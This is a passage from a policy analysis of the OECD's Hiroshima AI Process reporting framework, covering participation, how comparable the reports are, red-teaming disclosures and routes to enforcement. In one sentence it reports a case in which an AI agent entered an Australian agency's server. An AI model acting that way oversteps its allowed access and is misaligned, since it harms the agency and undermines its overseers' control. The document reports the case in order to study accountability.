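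On balance the mix is an improvement, mainly because the ticks give readers a starting point that version 1 lacked. A short text box on testing methods next to the red-teaming ticks would improve it further.

### Reports on companies or on models

The OECD let companies choose whether to report on the whole organisation or on particular models. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues studied, 13 covered company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of specific models, and one was mainly about models.

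Company-wide reports show who is in charge, how staff report problems and what happens after an incident, which documents about a single model often leave out. They also go out of date more slowly, which matters in a scheme with yearly updates. Many large developers already publish a system card for each major model, so a second set of model reports would duplicate much of that work.

Risks and safeguards differ between models. A company may test its flagship model for months and release a smaller one after a week of testing. If it reports that it "conducts red teaming", readers will tend to assume this applies to both.

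The OECD arguably made this worse in version 2.0. Under question 15.A, companies tick what their public documents contain "for any of your AI products", so a company that publishes red-teaming results for one of its 20 products ticks the same box as one that publishes them for all 20. The questions on secure testing and privacy have similar wording. The OECD could fix much of this without model-level reports by having companies list their main models at the start and note which practices apply to each.

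### Public or confidential answers

Developers could answer more frankly if their answers were confidential. A developer might tell a trusted official that its safeguards failed in a test last month, or explain exactly how it protects its model weights. Publishing the test failure would worry customers, and publishing the security details might help someone steal the weights. Version 2.0 has five follow-up questions on cybersecurity, including one on protection against insiders, and a prudent company will answer them in general terms.

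But confidential answers are only useful if someone reads them critically and can act on them, as regulators can. The OECD Secretariat cannot act on a worrying answer and has ruled out assessing substance, so a confidential report would mostly go unused. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, an article comparing the scheme with EU law, treats public reporting as one of the main differences between the two.

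Publishing the reports at least lets people outside the OECD scrutinize them. A customer can raise a vague answer in contract talks, a journalist can compare a report with a leaked document, and a former employee may know that a committee described in a report has never met. For a body with the OECD's limited powers, public reports are a better choice than confidential ones, even though they will be weakest on security and failures.

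The rules would allow a compromise, because the OECD may already ask for non-public supporting information. For instance, a company could publicly disclose that an outside firm had tested its protection of model weights, and show the Secretariat the test report in confidence. The Secretariat could then confirm that the report exists and that the dates match, which is closer to checking a link than to judging the company's security.

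## Who submits reports, who does not, and why?

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 of them under version 1 and 35 under version 2.0. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both rounds. Meta and xAI have reported in neither, and companies based in China are not eligible.

### The 2025 round

Counts of reporting organizations for 2025 range from 17 to 25, mainly because they were made on different dates. In *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the OECD announced the first 19 reports, but its list has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. The Center for AI and Digital Policy names only 17 first-wave reporters in *Hiroshima AI Process* because it leaves out two very small firms, MGOIT and West Lake.

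| Count | Reached on | Newly included |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | The first batch |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys |

The OECD's 2025 study covered 20 reports, according to its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. The OECD writes on its page about the framework that the study covered 25, but that cannot be right, because only 20 reports existed when the study came out in September.

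Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 reports available in late November 2025. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American ones seven. Canada and Germany had two reports each, while Romania, Denmark, South Korea and Israel had one each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, three had 50 to 249, three had fewer than ten, and none had 10 to 49. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom took part, although all three countries are in the G7.

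### The 2026 round

By the end of May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0, and 31 did so between June and September. The OECD published all 31 reports on 2 October and added four in November. The OECD lists Anthropic's report under the second quarter, so readers probably waited at least three months to see it.

Reports from France rose from none in 2025 to ten in 2026, the biggest change and the highest total of any country. Japan had eight and the United States seven. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, and Japan, which led in 2025, had started the process. Participation seems to depend a good deal on whether a government promotes the scheme at home. Italy and the United Kingdom still have no reports.

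Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had submitted another report by 19 November. The other nine include Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. All nine had by then gone more than 12 months without a new report, which is a ground for removal from the HAIP Brand page.

Only about 20 of the organisations on the OECD's May pledge list had reported by 19 November. Those still missing include Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando, along with many French start-ups. Pledging is free and sets no deadline for reporting, so some of these organisations may never report, though they may also just be late. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names ten major firms that had pledged when version 1 opened in February 2025. Nine published their reports that April, and Amazon followed on 31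 October. More reports may arrive before 15 January 2027, the cut-off for the OECD's next analytical report.

The pledge list is a poor guide in the other direction too, since Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi all reported without appearing on it.

### Which leading developers are missing?

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported under 2.0 by 19 November 2026 | Other involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Task force |
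| Google | Yes | Yes | Task force |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Task force |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Task force |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Pledged in May 2026 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Task force; pledged in May 2026 |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Task force; pledged in May 2026 |
| Meta | No | No | Task force |
| xAI | No | No | None on the OECD's lists |
| Developers based in China | No | No | Not eligible |

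Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 members of the task force that advised the OECD on the first questionnaire had reported by late 2025. OpenText has since reported too, bringing the total to nine if Google and Google DeepMind are counted separately. The eight that have not reported, according to the list in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, are Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI, a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and the non-profit SaferAI. Turnout is slightly better than these figures suggest, because the laboratory and SaferAI are not the kind of developer the code addresses. The companies have less excuse for not reporting. Meta, for example, helped to shape the questions but has not answered them in either round.

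The reports contain little from Meta, Mistral AI and several Chinese developers, which have released the weights of many of their models. The code asks companies to monitor their systems after release, which is most difficult for those that release weights.

China is not an OECD member, an Adherent or a member of the Global Partnership on AI, so its developers meet none of the three eligibility criteria. Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but it cannot file a report under the G7 framework from its Chinese base. In January 2026, the rules also appeared to exclude firms from 13 Friends Group countries. Two of these countries, Indonesia and Thailand, are negotiating to join the OECD, and joining would make their firms eligible. The Friends Group has grown since, so the number of excluded countries may have changed.

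The eligibility rules exclude organisations in the United Arab Emirates. This is probably the most important exclusion of leading developers outside China, because two organisations there signed the Seoul commitments. The rules explain few of the absences elsewhere. More than 40 countries are eligible, but organisations from only 11 have ever reported.

### Why companies take part

The best evidence on motives comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). In April and May 2025, the three researchers, all from Japanese universities, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 reporters for 30 to 45 minutes per company, usually speaking to the people who had drafted the report. Seven of the companies were Japanese (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten) and four were American (Microsoft, Salesforce,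 OpenAI and Google). Interviewees spoke for themselves, not their employers, and on a promise of anonymity. Most also attended a meeting with officials and academics in Tokyo on 3 June.

The researchers interviewed 11 companies, all of them large. They could not interview eight others, including Anthropic and every small or medium-sized organisation in the first batch. The study therefore helps explain why large companies report, but it has no first-hand evidence about smaller ones or about companies that did not report. Some interviews included several companies at once, which may have made participants less frank.

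Interviewees had five audiences in mind:

- **International bodies.** Some companies wanted to show the G7 and the OECD that they follow emerging norms. They also hoped that one report might eventually satisfy several national laws.
- **Governments and regulators.** A company could present itself as responsible and perhaps influence future rules.
- **Business customers.** A report can answer questions that a buyer would ask before signing a contract.
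- **The public.** This audience included shareholders and students looking for jobs.
- **Their own staff.** Many interviewees valued what the company learned while preparing the report.

The last of these is perhaps the most interesting, because the company gains even if no outsider reads the report. To answer a question about incidents, for example, the policy team has to find out who would take charge by asking engineers and lawyers. Interviewees described better co-ordination between departments and a clearer shared understanding of who was accountable. They had just finished the work, so their impressions may be somewhat generous.

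To prepare their reports, some companies mostly rearranged material they had already published, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to other departments and get their help. Interviewees also complained that few people inside or outside their companies knew what the framework was for. One thought interest from investors would be a strong incentive to report.

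Companies have given some of the same reasons in public. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), an article for the OECD, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues that differing national rules are a main obstacle to responsible AI adoption and that a common framework would help. The OECD warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so for now reporting under HAIP can save a company only some drafting.

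Publicity is another motive. OpenText (2026) announced on 29 May, the day after version 2.0 launched, that it was among the first Canadian companies to join. The OECD published OpenText's report on 2 October, so the company got credit for transparency four months before anyone could read its disclosures.

### Why others stay away

For a small firm, the main burden of reporting is staff time. Bogen and colleagues found that small and medium-sized firms may lack the people and the policy knowledge to work through the questionnaire. Many also depend on suppliers for the answers. For example, a ten-person company that adapts another developer's model for use by dentists cannot say much about how that developer chose its training data. Some specialised firms thought the scheme was meant only for developers of foundation models.

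A small firm can also gain more than a famous one from being on the OECD's website. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some small developers used their reports partly to advertise their compliance expertise. This may explain why a few consultancies have submitted reports when much larger companies have not.

Version 2.0 should make reporting less burdensome because it has tick boxes and labels questions by role. Japan's government has also written a guide for newcomers, summarised in *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*. The guide translates each question, explains its purpose, and describes common answers and good practice from the first round. It is useful, but a firm that copies the common answers will produce a report much like everyone else's.

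It is too early, and the numbers are too small, to tell whether small firms will keep reporting. Three of the six small and medium-sized organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, compared with 12 of the 18 large ones in Bogen and colleagues' sample.

Large developers can spare a few days of staff time, so the time required is an unconvincing explanation for why Meta and xAI have not reported. They may see little benefit, or they may not want to make their practices easier to compare with those of rivals, but no study has established their reasons. Bogen and colleagues sought views from organisations that had not reported, but they recruited survey respondents through social media and mailing lists, and researchers were the largest group among the 110 who replied. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Some companies may therefore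 not report because they know too little about the framework, but this is not a plausible explanation for Meta, which is a task-force member.

### The objection to ranking

At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented draft criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly, and the OECD recorded their argument that ranking could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025) noted in its slides that many companies shared a narrower objection to ranking reports without allowing for differences in business model.

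A crude safety score could discourage honest reporting. Suppose one developer admits that its safeguards failed in three of 1,000 attempts, and another writes only that it tests thoroughly. The second would score higher, and the first would leave out its figure the next year. Ema and colleagues concluded that people should treat a report as a "credit for transparency efforts", and that any audits should happen outside the framework.

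But this objection applies only to bad scoring. If scores rewarded specific answers, a developer that disclosed its failures would score higher. The companies also volunteered for a scheme whose stated purposes include making their practices comparable, so they have little basis for objecting when readers compare them.

### More useful reports or more reporters?

The same conflict affects the questions. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's 100 largest companies, found that 71 publicly reported some measure against AI risks but rarely connected a measure to a particular risk. The study recommends that reporting frameworks require this connection. Version 2.0 has no question about it, so a company can describe its risk management at length without naming any risk it faces.

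A company might have to fill in a table with its main risks in one column and its safeguards in the other. Readers would learn a lot from an empty cell in the safeguards column, so the company's lawyers might advise it not to report at all. Bogen and colleagues, who want more detail, accept that too many requests could discourage companies from reporting, especially small ones.

There is little sign of this so far. Version 2.0 made reports easier to compare, and participation rose from 25 organisations to 35. Of the leading model developers that reported in 2025, only Amazon has not yet reported again, and it has pledged to. However, the OECD also made the form easier to complete, and France recruited many newcomers, so the increase does not show that companies would accept much harder questions.

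The OECD could avoid part of the dilemma by asking more of some organisations than of others. Bogen and colleagues suggest a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity, which would let the main questionnaire stay demanding. Version 2.0 already separates model developers from deployers, so the OECD could require only developers to complete the table of risks and safeguards. They have the staff to do so, and their answers matter most to everyone who builds on their models.

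Developers could still refuse to report, and losing OpenAI or Google would damage the scheme more than losing a dozen consultancies. Stronger incentives would make refusal less likely. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large deployers take good reports into account when they choose suppliers, partners or projects to fund. If a health service gave weight to a full report in its tenders, a developer that stopped reporting could lose sales. At present, it would mainly risk awkward questions about why it had stopped, which a company that has never reported doesn't face.

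## What do the reports say, and can readers compare or check them?

The 24 reports from 2025 that Bogen and colleagues studied total 500 pages. Few customers or officials will read them all, so most will depend on two reviews. The OECD published one in September 2025. Bogen and colleagues, a team convened by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published a more critical one four months later.

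### What companies reported in 2025

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses 20 of the reports for the OECD. According to the OECD's summary, many organisations test their systems with red teaming and AI-assisted tools, and combine numerical measures with expert judgement. Developers of highly capable models have also set capability thresholds, and they add safeguards when a model crosses one, for example by being good enough at finding software vulnerabilities.

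The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, says that every organisation described several layers of protection. Each layer can catch some of what the others miss. A developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen its answers, and release it to a small group of users first.

The OECD also found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced evaluation methods and to look at systemic risks, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations concentrated on problems in their own sector. Bogen and colleagues noticed that many smaller developers wrote in detail about testing but said little about governance. A firm with eight employees may have no risk committee to describe. Telecommunications and IT services firms, by contrast, described their ethics committees and legal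 reviews thoroughly but wrote little about the risks of frontier models.

Content provenance, the subject of Action 7 in the code, was a clear weakness. Most organisations tell users through their policies or product design that they are dealing with AI, but far fewer can mark the content itself. A notice on a chatbot's page doesn't help someone who later comes across a generated photograph on social media. Some larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials, which are records attached to a file that show where it came from.

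Companies also differed in how much they disclosed about training data. Some had documented their open-weight models thoroughly, but others disclosed much less, especially those that sell to businesses. These suppliers often give information about limitations and risks to clients under contract instead of publishing it. A hospital still choosing a supplier therefore has only the public report, which may contain far less than existing clients know.

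The OECD's two summaries are limited as evidence because they rely entirely on what volunteers wrote about themselves. They also describe practices with words such as "many" and "several", so a reader cannot tell whether eight organisations do something or 15. The OECD (2025) was less careful about these limits in its press release about the analysis. It credited the leading developers with "significant steps" towards sturdier and safer systems, and concluded in its summary that transparency was becoming "a norm, not an exception". Reports from 20 self-selected organisations cannot show that transparency is becoming a norm, particularly when Meta and xAI were not among them.

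### AI agents in the 2026 reports

The tick boxes in version 2.0 make it easier for the OECD to report figures. OECD staff have so far published two articles on the 31 reports from June to September 2026. The second covers the 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents.

| What the organisation reported | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying the risks of agents | 20 |
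| How it covers agents in its risk management across the lifecycle | 16 |
| Risk assessments of the whole system, beyond the model | 8 |

The last row is probably the most useful. An assessment of the whole system covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to, and the work it supports. For the invoice-paying agent, most of the danger comes from the connection to the bank account. A language model that does well in ordinary safety tests can still pay a fraudster if it has permission to make transfers and fails to detect that an invoice is forged, so a developer that tested only the model would miss this risk.

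Like the large companies, one firm with fewer than ten employees takes this wider view. It reported that it assesses which connectors each AI tool can reach and "what it could do without human action".

All these figures count what organisations say about themselves. Some of the 20 organisations may have described a practice they rarely use. The figures could also be too low, because a company may assess whole systems without mentioning it. So the OECD's finding does not show that 18 of the 26 assess only the model.

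The counts also give each organisation equal weight. Some reporters have a handful of internal research agents, while others have put agentic features into thousands of product releases. A lack of specific practices at one of the largest developers would matter much more than the same gap at a small consultancy, but each would change the total by one. Readers cannot yet tell whether practice is improving, because version 1 had no question on agents.

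### Why the reports are hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues read the reports, ran a survey, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. The 110 survey responses came from a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, so they can show what kinds of complaint exist but not how common each one is. The findings about the reports themselves are more reliable because anyone can check them against the reports.

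Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, and that one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study was published. There is little sign that these ties softened the study's conclusions, some of which are harshest on large developers.

#### Length and scope

The reports ran from nine to 60 pages, and half had 17 or fewer. Length had little to do with company size or model power. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, while Anthropic wrote ten. TELUS Digital wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

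The reports also differed in scope and point of view. Eight organisations wrote mostly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. A developer might answer a question about how it evaluates risk by describing attacks on a model it has trained, while a deployer might describe how it chooses a supplier. Both answers can be good, but a reader cannot sensibly rank them.

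#### Links in place of answers

About a third of the reports linked extensively to outside pages. Some companies used these links to add detail to an answer, and others used them in place of a written answer. About a third also referred back to earlier answers in the same report.

Large companies that had already published a lot relied most on links. Bogen and colleagues point out that, oddly, the companies with the most public scrutiny and the most staff to write full answers may as a result give the least detailed ones.

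A company can reasonably prefer to link, because linking avoids maintaining two versions of the same text and the linked page may be longer and more current than a questionnaire answer. But a page that the company keeps updating is a poor record of what it reported on a particular date. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put the information directly into their answers, even if they have to copy and paste it, and briefly explain what each link contains.

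#### Few numbers, and plans mixed with practice

Organisations described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most also mixed plans with existing practice. If a company writes that an ethics committee reviews its high-risk projects, for instance, readers cannot tell whether the committee has already reviewed any or has yet to meet.

The reports lack detail partly because many of the OECD's questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to answer that they did. On privacy, companies mentioned their policies but seldom explained how they remove personal details from training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed.

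More numbers would help only if companies also described the tests behind them. A developer whose safeguards failed in 3% of attempts may have faced much more skilled attackers than one whose safeguards failed in 1%. Microsoft's 2025 report similarly warns that many widely used benchmarks are poor guides to how a system will behave in real settings. These limitations are a better reason to explain a figure than to omit it.

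Readers also have few tools for comparing answers. The OECD's website lets them browse reports by keyword, country and reporting period. Bogen and colleagues asked for additional filters by organisation type, company size and question. Without these, a bank that wants to see how every application developer responds to incidents will mostly have to open the reports one at a time.

### Two answers on red teaming

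Two developers' answers to question 1c of version 1, on testing and red teaming, show how much the reports can differ. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer is one 20-word sentence that refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. In Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer is about 500 words long.

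Anthropic likewise answered 33 of the 39 questions with little more than a pointer to its own web pages. An undated copy of the hub contains some of the missing information. There, Anthropic lists techniques that it "may employ", including red teaming, in which its own staff and outsiders look for problems such as deception, unexpected new abilities and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). Because of the word "may", readers cannot tell which techniques Anthropic used on which model.

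Microsoft reports that its product teams usually do their own manual red teaming, and that the company reviews the results before launch. For products and models it has designated high-risk, the AI Red Team, an independent group set up in 2018, does this work instead of the product teams. All of these teams also use automated tools to produce many variations of an attack that a person has devised.

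In the preceding answer, Microsoft explains how it measures risks on a larger scale. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system under test. A second model judges each conversation, following instructions written by human experts. Staff then compare some of its judgements with human ones and adjust the instructions. Microsoft does not say in that answer how often the second model and the humans agree.

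| What a reader might want to know | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the red teaming? | Not in the report; the hub mentions internal and external testers | Usually the product team; the AI Red Team for high-risk models and products |
| What do the testers look for? | Not in the report; the hub gives examples such as deception and jailbreaking | Security flaws and "responsible AI" risks |
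| Which tools do they use? | Not in the report | Several, including PyRIT, which Microsoft has published |
| How often did attacks succeed? | Not in the report; Anthropic states that its public documents include red-teaming results | Not in the answer |
| What if a risk is too high? | A link to the Responsible Scaling Policy, under another question | Under another question: a pause in development and deployment if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk |

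After reading Microsoft's answer, a bank choosing an AI assistant for its staff could ask whether Microsoft designated the product as high-risk, because this determines whether an independent team attacked it before launch. A regulator could ask for the records of Microsoft's pre-launch review of red-teaming results. Neither would learn from the answer whether the product did well in the tests. The figures Microsoft gives are about the popularity of PyRIT, which had received more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and this suggests that other developers find the tool useful.

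The bank would learn much less from Anthropic's report alone. Its links lead to a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's newest model at the time, and Anthropic states that its public documents contain the red-teaming results. A reader who searches these documents might therefore find more evidence about a particular model than Microsoft's answer provides. Anthropic's short report is still much worse for comparison, because the reader has to find the relevant passages and decide which of them answer the question.

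Microsoft's 60 pages are not easy to use either. The answers refer to one another, and one cites a "Section 5D", although the fifth theme of the questionnaire has only questions a and b. Both companies filed new reports in 2026 under version 2.0, so these answers show how they answered open questions in 2025. Their current practices may differ.

### Which claims can an outsider check?

Readers can check some of what companies write, most easily the claims about products. Microsoft reported, for example, that all images from its Bing Image Creator include content credentials. Anyone can create an image and inspect the file. Developers can also download PyRIT and try it.

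Claims about publication are nearly as easy to check. Anthropic reported that it publishes a system card, or an addendum to one, with each model release. A journalist could list the company's releases and check whether each has a card with the same date.

Claims about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. Anthropic reported that all its staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join, and Microsoft reported that its AI Red Team is independent of product teams. An employee or an auditor with access to the company could confirm or deny either claim, but a customer could not. Many of the claims that matter most for safety are of this kind, including claims about who can stop a release and whether anyone has ever done so.

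Links cause a further problem because the linked text can change. Anthropic filed its report in April 2025, and many of its answers link to a page called *Voluntary Commitments*. By July 2026, that page discussed how the company complies with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that the governor signed five months after the report was filed. The update was reasonable and probably useful to most visitors, but a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic did what it described in April 2025 needs the old text, which may be unavailable unless someone saved a copy.

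Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of their reports someone independent has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Some organisations in the first round mentioned outside audits or expert panels. Readers need the details because a company might mention a genuine information security certificate close to a description of its red teaming, even though the certificate is no evidence that the red teaming was any good.

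Clearer guidance on how to answer would also help, and would be a smaller change. Bogen and colleagues list questions that a good answer on risk should address, such as how a company ranks its risks, whether its safety teams are independent of commercial pressure, who decides in a high-risk situation, and what part the board plays. They also suggest that the OECD publish short examples of good answers. Specific answers would still be unverified, but they would be easier to prove wrong. For example, a former employee could more easily contradict a company that names the committee responsible for releases than one that writes only of "robust governance".

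### The risks that companies leave out

A report can describe real safeguards in detail and still omit the risks that matter most. The best evidence on which risks companies mention comes from their public documents more generally. *Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, covers 200 companies: the world's 100 largest by stock-market value in December 2025, and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification.

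Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate that 62% did not, give or take about eight percentage points. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

The researchers compared this with the views of 272 experts on AI risk. Almost no company acknowledged some of the risks the experts considered most severe, such as dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power in those who control advanced AI, and races to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

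The researchers chose companies by stock-market value, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed in December 2025. This is an important gap for anyone interested in frontier developers, since both companies have published a good deal about severe risks. The researchers also acknowledge that silence is an imperfect sign of neglect, because a company may manage a risk without writing about it.

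In version 1 of the Hiroshima reports, the OECD asked companies directly how they define and classify risks. Microsoft named three capabilities that trigger extra review of a model: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and the ability to do expert-level work, including AI research, without human help. This list comes close to what the experts meant by dangerous capabilities. When asked directly, companies seem to disclose risks that they tend to leave out of their ordinary documents. The evidence for this is thin, however, because Microsoft had already published the same list in its frontier model framework.

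Saeri and colleagues call the Hiroshima framework an initial attempt to standardise disclosure and describe it as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They recommend linking risks to measures, but companies are not asked to do this in version 2.0. A company can therefore name biological weapons as a risk in one answer and tick output filters, staff training and third-party red teaming in another. Readers cannot tell whether the filters are meant to block instructions for making a toxin or rude language.

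Saeri and colleagues also suggest that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others that suit their sector and their role in AI. At present, if a company doesn't mention misalignment, readers can't tell whether it never considered the risk or considered it and found that it did not apply. With a fixed list, the company would have to enter something, even if only "not relevant to our products". But a fixed list goes out of date, and a small firm that adapts someone else's model would have to work through many risks that it can do little about.

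### Learning from the reports

The OECD's answer to complaints about comparison is that it wants organisations to learn from one another and does not want to rank them. In its 2025 summary, it described the reports as good-faith contributions that should foster collaboration rather than competition, and proposed regular workshops for participants to share good practice. *Inside AI risk management*, written by OECD staff, also lists peer learning among the framework's aims.

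Some companies see risk management in the same way. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), Muneki Nemoto of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT writes that the company treats AI risk management as an area for collaboration rather than competition. This is sensible because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, and a scandal at one developer can damage trust in the rest.

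Companies can also learn from each other's reports even if the reports are not scored or ranked. For example, a software firm that lets its product teams test their own work could read Microsoft's answer and set up a separate team for its riskiest products.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the current reports. Customers choosing between suppliers need to compare them whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. Learning also depends on much of the information the reports leave out. To judge whether Microsoft's automated tests are worth copying, a firm needs to know how often the AI judge is wrong, what the tests failed to catch, and how much staff time they take.

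The OECD saw a greater willingness among companies to share lessons from failures. Bogen and colleagues, who read mostly the same reports, found it difficult to tell from them what problems organisations face in carrying out their policies. Both observations could be correct if companies share their failures outside the reports. Anthropic reported that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, it had signed an agreement to ease the exchange of information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Some of the most useful lessons therefore probably circulate privately among a few large developers, leaving the small firms that would gain most from peer learning with only the public reports.

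## What can be done when a company does not do what it reported?

The OECD's only sanction is to remove a company from the HAIP Brand page. Anything stronger has to come from a court, a regulator, a customer or a government, usually under rules written for other purposes.

### Removal from the HAIP Brand page

The OECD lists four grounds for removal:

- the company is not based in an eligible jurisdiction;
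- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for an additional submission;
- it acted in a way that is "not in line with its submission", or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the fourth ground is about whether a company's conduct matches its report. It is fairly broad, covering both a report that was false from the start and a true report that the company later stopped following. But the OECD says only that it "may" remove a company, and the penalty for deceiving readers is the same as for filing late. The OECD's published rules do not name the person who decides, set a standard of evidence or give the company a right of reply. A company that expects to be removed could also withdraw first.

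The OECD does not seem to have removed any company. At the end of November 2026, it still listed all 25 reports from 2025. SoftBank's and Preferred Networks' reports were more than 19 months old, and neither company had published a newer one. This evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from the list of reports and not the Brand page itself. But if the OECD does not enforce the yearly deadline, which is easy to check, it will probably not enforce the fourth ground, which would take an investigation.

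### Who would find out?

The Secretariat checks only formalities, so someone else would have to discover that a company had not done what it reported. Employees are in the best position to notice, but they may risk their jobs by speaking up, and the OECD's rules include no procedure for anyone to submit evidence.

The company may be the only one that knows it did not do what it reported. For example, in the Medicare case described below, an AI agent entered an Australian agency's server, and the agency learned of it from the agent's developer.

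### The levers outside the framework

| Lever | Who can act | What they must show | Use on AI claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | Regulators, state attorneys general and, in some countries, consumers | A statement likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them | Yes, mostly on how well products work; a Texas case on safety claims is pending |
| Securities law | Regulators and investors | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors; investors who sue for fraud must also prove intent or recklessness, and a loss | Yes, on what AI products could do |
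| Contracts and public procurement | The customer or public buyer | That the supplier broke a promise in the contract, or made a false statement to win it or get paid | No known case about a Hiroshima report |
| National Contact Points | Anyone with a legitimate interest | A substantiated concern under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises | Surveillance software; no known case about a Hiroshima report |

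#### Consumer protection

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. In 2025, the FTC barred Workado from advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate without evidence, because tests had found that the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

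The FTC has also policed a voluntary scheme much like this one, the Safe Harbor arrangement, under which American companies certified every year that they followed a set of European privacy principles. In January 2014, the FTC settled with 12 companies that had let their certification lapse but still claimed to be members. A company that kept advertising its HAIP Brand listing after removal would be in a similar position.

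The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 deals directly with codes of conduct. A trader that breaks a code it has publicly agreed to follow can be found to have misled consumers, if this is likely to affect what they buy. But the commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified", and the directive expressly excludes aspirational ones. Companies on the HAIP Brand page have committed to the Hiroshima code, so they could meet the first condition. Most of the code would fail the second, because nobody can verify whether a company has done what is "appropriate".

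The largest current test is a lawsuit over marketing, which Texas filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026 under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", and that OpenAI misrepresented its safety. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models. No court has ruled on the claims, which concern a consumer product. Few consumers will read a Hiroshima report, so it would be harder to show that a false answer in one had misled them.

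#### Securities law

Investors are a more plausible audience. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI system for taking drive-through orders, but imposed no fine. The company had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people were still helping with most orders.

That case was about what a product could do. The best precedent for claims about safety practices comes from mining. After a dam owned by the Brazilian company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the SEC alleged that Vale had misled investors about the safety of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. A false statement in a voluntary report can therefore be expensive if it is specific and important to the share price.

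Omitting information is legally safer for a company than misstating it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it creates a half-truth, meaning that it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that reports nine successful tests and omits a failed tenth might have told a half-truth, while one that reports no results probably has not.

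#### Contracts and public procurement

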